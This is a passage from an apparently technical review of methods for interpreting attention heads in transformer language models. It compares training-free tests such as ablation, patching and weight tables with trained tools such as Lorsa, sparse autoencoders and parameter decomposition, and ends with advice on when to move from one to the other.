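The opposite mistake is to give one computation several labels. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models on copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using tokens that were rare, common or in between in the training data. For each frequency band, an automated search removed the connections with the smallest patching effects, leaving a circuit. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger.

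When the researchers ran each circuit on tokens from the other bands, this apparent specialisation disappeared, because connections found for one band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within one band also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search itself. As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers that used two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

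Their results show that two different lists of components are not enough to establish two mechanisms, but they do not rule out specialisation within individual heads or at particular token positions. To test whether the circuits that ACC++ found for different orders of two names are distinct mechanisms, an analyst would also have to run each circuit on the other kind of sentence.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common shortcut raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. The shortcut keeps every outgoing connection from the selected components, rather than only the connections that the search selected. Much of the performance that a list of heads recovers may therefore come from connections that the explanation omits.

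### What each kind of evidence supports

The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence can support by itself, with the comparison that the claim needs.

| Evidence | Strongest claim | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | The head attends to this kind of token on texts like these | The best rule based only on position; texts from another source |
| QK weights or a traced score | These properties of the two tokens raise the head's attention score | Competing tokens; random directions or rotated singular vectors |
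| OV table | If the head attends to this token, it directly promotes or suppresses these others | Mismatched pairs; random matrices; the head's output on real prompts |
| Direct logit attribution | On these prompts, the head directly favours one answer over another | Prompts with the opposite answer; a check for later erasure |
| Harm from ablation | The model does worse on this task without what the replacement removed | Several random sets from the same layers; other tasks; a second replacement |
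| Little change after ablation | The rest of the model can do without these heads on this task | Later heads measured again; supporting and opposing heads removed separately |
| Activation patching | Some of the difference between two prompts affects the answer through this head | Patches in both directions; prompts that differ in only one respect |
| Decodability or similarity | The head's output contains information about the task | Random heads from the same layers; prompts with the same answer but a different task |
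| Same-prompt repair | The model needs the head's output at these positions | Restoration at other positions |
| Cross-prompt transfer | The head's output can make the model do this task on another prompt | A source prompt with the same task; one with the same answer; a random vector of equal length |
| An ablation that keeps only the proposed rule | The rule reproduces this share of the head's effect, on this text and by this measure | The same procedure on other heads; a second measure; attention predicted from the rule |
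| Different circuits for different inputs | The search selected different components | Repeated searches on the same inputs; each circuit run on the other inputs |

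## Comparing training-free methods with trained tools

When the training-free tests leave part of a head's behaviour unexplained, an analyst can run more of them or use a tool that needs training. Such tools usually replace attention heads, or the vectors they read, with a larger set of simpler parts. The main argument for training-free methods is that they are general, since they apply to any transformer whose weights the analyst can access. They also let the analyst study the model itself rather than a substitute, and they need little data or computing.

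### How far the generality goes

A trained dictionary works only for the model it was trained on, and often for only one layer, whereas the training-free steps are much the same for every transformer. But a method that runs on any model doesn't necessarily produce useful results, since an analyst can compute an OV table even for a head with random weights. Elhelo and Geva ran MAPS on six models, but removing the heads it ranked highest had little effect on some abilities of the Llama models.

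The second advantage holds fully for weight analysis, which examines the model's own weights. Ablation and patching can push later layers into unusual states, so their results may also describe a model slightly different from the original.

Training-free methods take little compute mainly when they are used to study heads one at a time. Llama 3.1 8B has about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers, and path patching has to test each pair separately. A dictionary takes a lot of compute to train, but other analysts can reuse it, so avoiding training saves little if someone has already released one for the model.

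Newer architectures also make it less clear what counts as a head. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* describes grouped-query attention as almost universal in modern open models. In the models studied in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), either 28 query heads share four sets of keys and values, or 32 share eight. That paper argues that sharing makes heads easier to analyse because there are fewer keys and values to study. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) sensibly defines query heads and key-value heads separately.

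The distinction matters for a comparison in *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026). In Pythia every head has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention. Venkatesh removed heads from both until performance on a task fell by 80%. The table shows how many ablations this took for models of similar size. The last row follows from the number of query heads in each group.

| | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
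|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Induction | 22 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Factual recall | 50 | 1 | 93 | 1 |
| Query heads affected by each ablation | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in fewer heads, which would make many large models easier to study than their size suggests. But the head counts are not directly comparable because, as an appendix explains, removing one key-value head disables every query head that shares it. Six ablations can therefore disable up to 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. On indirect objects, the comparison becomes six heads in Qwen against two in Pythia. Only factual recall still shows a large gap in Qwen's favour, at six heads against 50.

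A second problem is that the decisive heads for indirect objects and factual recall were in the first layer of both these Qwen models. Removing them may damage the model generally, as zeroing a first-layer head did in Llama 3.1 8B. Venkatesh's control doesn't rule this out, because it removed a head from a middle layer. The two families also differ in training data and tokenizer, and Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of the architecture would require matched models trained with and without grouped queries.

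An analyst can avoid the counting problem by zeroing each query head's output after attention, since each query head has its own output matrix. Results for whole key-value groups belong in a separate column.

### When a head may be the wrong unit

A more serious objection is that the model's functions may not correspond to individual heads. Under the attention superposition hypothesis, one function is spread across several heads, and each head takes part in several functions.

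Toy models of this idea use skip-trigrams, which are rules linking two separated tokens to a next token, such as "keep … in" to "mind". As Elhage and colleagues showed, a single head that reads "keep" cannot tell whether "mind" or "bay" should follow. Two heads can solve this by attending to "keep" after different words. Suppose the model also needs a third rule, "keep … under" to "wraps", but still has only two heads. In this made-up solution, the numbers are what each head adds to the logits when it attends to "keep":

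| | Attends to "keep" after | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | "in" and "under" | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Head B | "at" and "under" | 0 | 3 | 2 |

After "in", only head A contributes, and "mind" scores highest. After "at", only head B contributes, and "bay" scores highest. After "under", the two heads' outputs add up to 3 for "mind", 3 for "bay" and 4 for "wraps", so "wraps" scores highest, although it wouldn't with either head alone.

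Tests on single heads would give confusing results for the third rule. If the analyst compares "wraps" with "mind", head A contributes −1 and seems to oppose the right answer, yet removing it makes the model answer "bay".

However, a computation spread over several heads is not necessarily in superposition. Anthropic researchers proposed a skip-trigram task in 2023 as an example of superposition, then found that two heads could solve a simpler version, with one head making a prediction and the other cancelling it where it was wrong. A comment on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* calls this a cautionary tale, because the analyst may not have understood the algorithm. The same doubt applies to the example above, since one could say that head A means "mind or wraps" and head B means "bay or wraps", which describes the model completely with two functions instead of three.

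A later toy model on Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, avoids this ambiguity by starting from known functions. The researchers created five heads with sparse attention and sparse OV weights, then trained a model with fewer heads to reproduce their combined output. In *Gated Attention Blocks*, a trained replacement block did the reverse in toy models, assigning each skip-trigram to a single head.

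In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported early experiments on an 18-layer transformer language model. They trained a multi-token transcoder, a network that predicts a layer's output from 100,000 features. Each feature moves between tokens using its own weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

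The mixtures should have some advantage, because a mixture can always reduce to a single head. But the restricted features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated, and the mixtures' extra flexibility explains these differences less easily. Jermyn and colleagues treat the result as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

They also found signs that some functions span layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. If some functions do span layers, even a tool that combines all the heads in one layer would miss part of them.

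One training-free response is to treat a group of heads as the unit of analysis, but the group needs a causal test. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) points out that heads may be active together only because they respond to the same input, and that removing some such groups might even help the model. Grouping also doesn't address the problem that each head may still have other jobs.

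### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads that each write along a single direction. Lorsa is trained to reproduce the original layer's output with only a few of these heads active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a layer's 32 heads become about 32,000, of which 128 are active per token. The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer, and its training data came from a pool of 800 million tokens.

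Some of the small heads have much narrower functions than ordinary heads. Given "36 + 62 =", three of them respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

To see where the small heads come from, He and colleagues measured how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributes to them. About half of the small heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. (The main text gives the share spread over several heads as 25%, but the full breakdown in the appendix gives about half.) By this measure, ordinary heads are reasonable units in many cases, but far from all.

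In one test, the replacement left about 11% of the variance in the attention output unexplained. Small heads in the same group share query and key weights, so they are not fully independent. Most small heads stayed inactive. He et al. note that Lorsa's errors resemble those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer. Agreement between the two tools is therefore weak evidence that neither has missed anything.

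### Explaining attention scores with learned features

QK attributions keep the original heads and explain their scores using learned features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. If f_a(i) is the activation of feature a at position i and d_a is its direction, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

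score(i, j) = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (d_a W_Q W_Kᵀ d_bᵀ) / √d_h + terms for biases and errors

The signals that ACC++ finds without training were somewhat harder to describe than sparse autoencoder features, which can also identify abstract properties that no single token expresses.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", for 1945. Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads respond to a "correct answer" feature on that option, especially when the current position signals that a multiple-choice answer is due. To test whether this feature controls the choice, they injected it into a wrong option and suppressed it on the right one. They also suppressed features for the name of an aunt or uncle in a prompt about "Aunt Sally", and the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

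The second experiment required intervening on 3% to 10% of the heads. Fewer than half as many were needed when the attention patterns of the rest were frozen, which suggests that other heads had been compensating. Learned features make an intervention more specific, but they do not prevent this self-repair.

The sum is exact only because it includes the error term, which contains everything the autoencoders failed to represent and which the method cannot explain. Kamath and colleagues chose autoencoders on the residual stream because two alternatives accumulated larger errors across layers. The analyst still has to compare tokens' scores by hand to find out why a head attended to one token instead of another.

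### Extracting rules from attention features

Competition between tokens is central to the rules in Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and used existing autoencoders for the inputs. They then looked for combinations of input features that activate each output feature, and found three kinds of rule:

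- A skip-gram rule activates the feature when two inputs occur in order, such as "If" followed later by "then".
- An absence rule suppresses it when a distractor is present. One feature responds to "://" followed by "com", but less strongly if "twitter" also appears, because that word draws attention away from "://".
- A counting rule depends on how often an input occurs. The activation of one feature tends to rise as "games" appears more often.

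About 100 skip-gram rules described most features fairly well, though the fit was worse in later layers. Absence rules are easy to miss when reading a feature's strongest examples, because those examples usually don't contain the distractor. To test these rules in the first layer, the researchers added one to four copies of a distractor to the text. The feature's average activation fell as the number of copies rose.

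The rules may fit less well on ordinary text, because the test compared each feature's 100 strongest examples with 100 examples where it was inactive and left out the weaker activations, which are hardest to classify. Training a separate autoencoder on each head also assumes that the head is the right unit, so the rules can't describe a feature that several heads produce together. Friedman and colleagues leave such features to future work and acknowledge that their input features may not be the best basis for rules.

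### Splitting the weights

In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a method that divides a model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) expresses each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. A piece can extend across all the heads in a layer. Training favours pieces that matter for only a few inputs at a time, so that few are needed for any one input, and the model should still work when the researchers remove any combination of the others. A second network learns to predict which pieces matter.

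The method produced about 10,000 active pieces when applied to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. An average of 205 of these pieces mattered at each token.

One head in the second layer looks like a previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the preceding token. But a single pair of query and key pieces produces attention to recent tokens in this head and several others. When Braun and colleagues removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been moderate or strong. Labeling only this one head "the previous-token head" would therefore miss part of the computation.

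The heads appeared to read largely different information from those recent tokens, although the evidence for this was weak. Other functions were concentrated in fewer heads. For example, a detector for phrases such as "it is" operated mainly in one head, with a smaller contribution from a second. So even in this small model, whether a head is a good unit of analysis depends on the function.

The error depends on how many pieces remain. With all of them in place, the model's loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72. When the researchers kept only the pieces with some estimated importance, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training. They also searched for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160, so the decomposition is not robust to a long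 search. Braun and colleagues note that complete robustness might not be desirable.

The same search exposed a problem with small circuits. In "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.59 after "lost". Keeping only six pieces raised this to 0.90, but also keeping an adversarially chosen set of the others reduced it to less than 0.0005. The six pieces are sufficient under one way of removing the rest, but they omit pieces that suppress competing answers. Braun and colleagues expect this problem to affect much of the research that looks for circuits by masking components. A circuit of attention heads that passes one ablation test may be incomplete for the same reason.

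### Changing the model instead

Unlike the tools above, which explain a fixed model, *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) changes the model to make it easier to explain. The method adds a gate to every connection between two tokens and continues training with a penalty on open gates. The penalty weakens automatically when the model's loss exceeds a chosen limit.

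| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

For GPT-2, trained on texts of 64 tokens, this leaves fewer than ten connections per head in each text. Circuits in the sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components.

The increase in loss is small, but it does not measure how closely the sparse model's mechanism resembles the original's. Draye and colleagues also trained the sparse models to match the originals' predictions, and OLMo's benchmark scores stayed close to their previous level. But Wiegreffe and Pinter had found that a second model can match the first one's predictions while attending to different tokens. A circuit found in the sparse model is thus a hypothesis about the original, and the analyst has to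 test it in the original. This objection does not apply if a developer deploys the sparse model itself.

### What trained tools assume

Trained tools also depend on a choice of unit. Lorsa assumes that each part of attention writes along one direction, and sparse autoencoders assume that a vector is a sum of a few features from a dictionary whose size the analyst chooses. A larger dictionary can split a broad feature into several narrow ones. Braun and colleagues saw no such splitting with their method, but the pieces it finds also depend on how training balances simplicity against accuracy.

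Learned features can suggest connections that the model does not use. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss weights that connect features only because their directions overlap. They consider these weights a central obstacle to extending explanations of single prompts to the whole model. Training-free weight tables have the same problem, but training a dictionary does not remove it.

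The way attention is computed also supports keeping the head as a unit. Each head applies its own softmax, so attention weights are normalized within each head rather than across the layer. A function spread over several heads still depends on their separate softmaxes. Consistent with this, Lorsa's performance fell sharply when it had fewer independent sets of query and key weights than the layer had heads.

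### Choosing when to stop

The choice depends on what the analyst wants to claim and on which training-free test has failed.

- If the claim concerns one head on a defined kind of text, training-free methods are usually enough. A good stopping point is when the proposed rule reproduces most of the head's effect on new text and does so better than on other heads.
- If no single head accounts for a behaviour, remove and patch groups of heads before training anything. In a model with grouped-query attention, test query heads and key-value groups separately.
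- If the analyst knows where a head attends but cannot say what it responds to, learned features are the natural next step. Look for a released dictionary first.
- If several heads produce one function together, or one head has several functions that the analyst can't separate, consider Lorsa or parameter decomposition. Parameter decomposition has so far worked only on small language models, which limits its use on current ones.
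- Before relying on a replacement, compare its error with the effect under study. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.02 and the replacement raises it by 0.23, the replacement may have lost the behaviour entirely.
- Retrain a model for sparse attention only if the sparse model is itself of interest, or if it can supply hypotheses to test on the original.

Whichever tool suggests an explanation, the analyst should test it by intervening on the original model.
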